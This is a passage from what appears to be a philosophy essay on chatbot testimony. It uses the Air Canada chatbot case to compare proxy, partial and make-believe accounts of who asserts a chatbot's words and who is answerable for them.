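Even on the proxy account, a speaker can assert something without reporting it. Air Canada had its own policy on record, so it was in a perfect position to report it. But the chatbot's answer contradicted the policy, so it presumably wasn't based on it. If so, the airline told Moffatt something false without reporting anything, just as the man who slept until two did when he told the police about a van.

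Sparrow and Flenady hold that the "assertions" of machines can justify belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. That seems too strict as a rule about evidence, because someone can justifiably believe a reliable thermometer even if nobody has accepted responsibility for it. It is more plausible as a rule about testimony, where we take someone's word. Moffatt wanted to know what the airline would do, and the airline could bind itself in a way that even a perfectly accurate chatbot couldn't.

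The proxy and partial accounts are also compatible, since a company can be answerable for the words of something that only partly asserts them, much as Bart is answerable for Lisa's shopping. This combination fits a customer-service chatbot well, but it doesn't help with the case of the driver who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a bridge, because that chatbot may have no principal to speak for.

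A human representative of the airline conceded that the chatbot's words were misleading, and what that admission amounted to depends on who made the original claim. On the proxy account, the airline was partly taking back its own claim. On Mallory's make-believe account, it was admitting that a prop was faulty and promising to repair it. If the chatbot was itself a speaker, even a partial one, then someone else had corrected it, and until the update it could have kept telling customers that they had 90 days.
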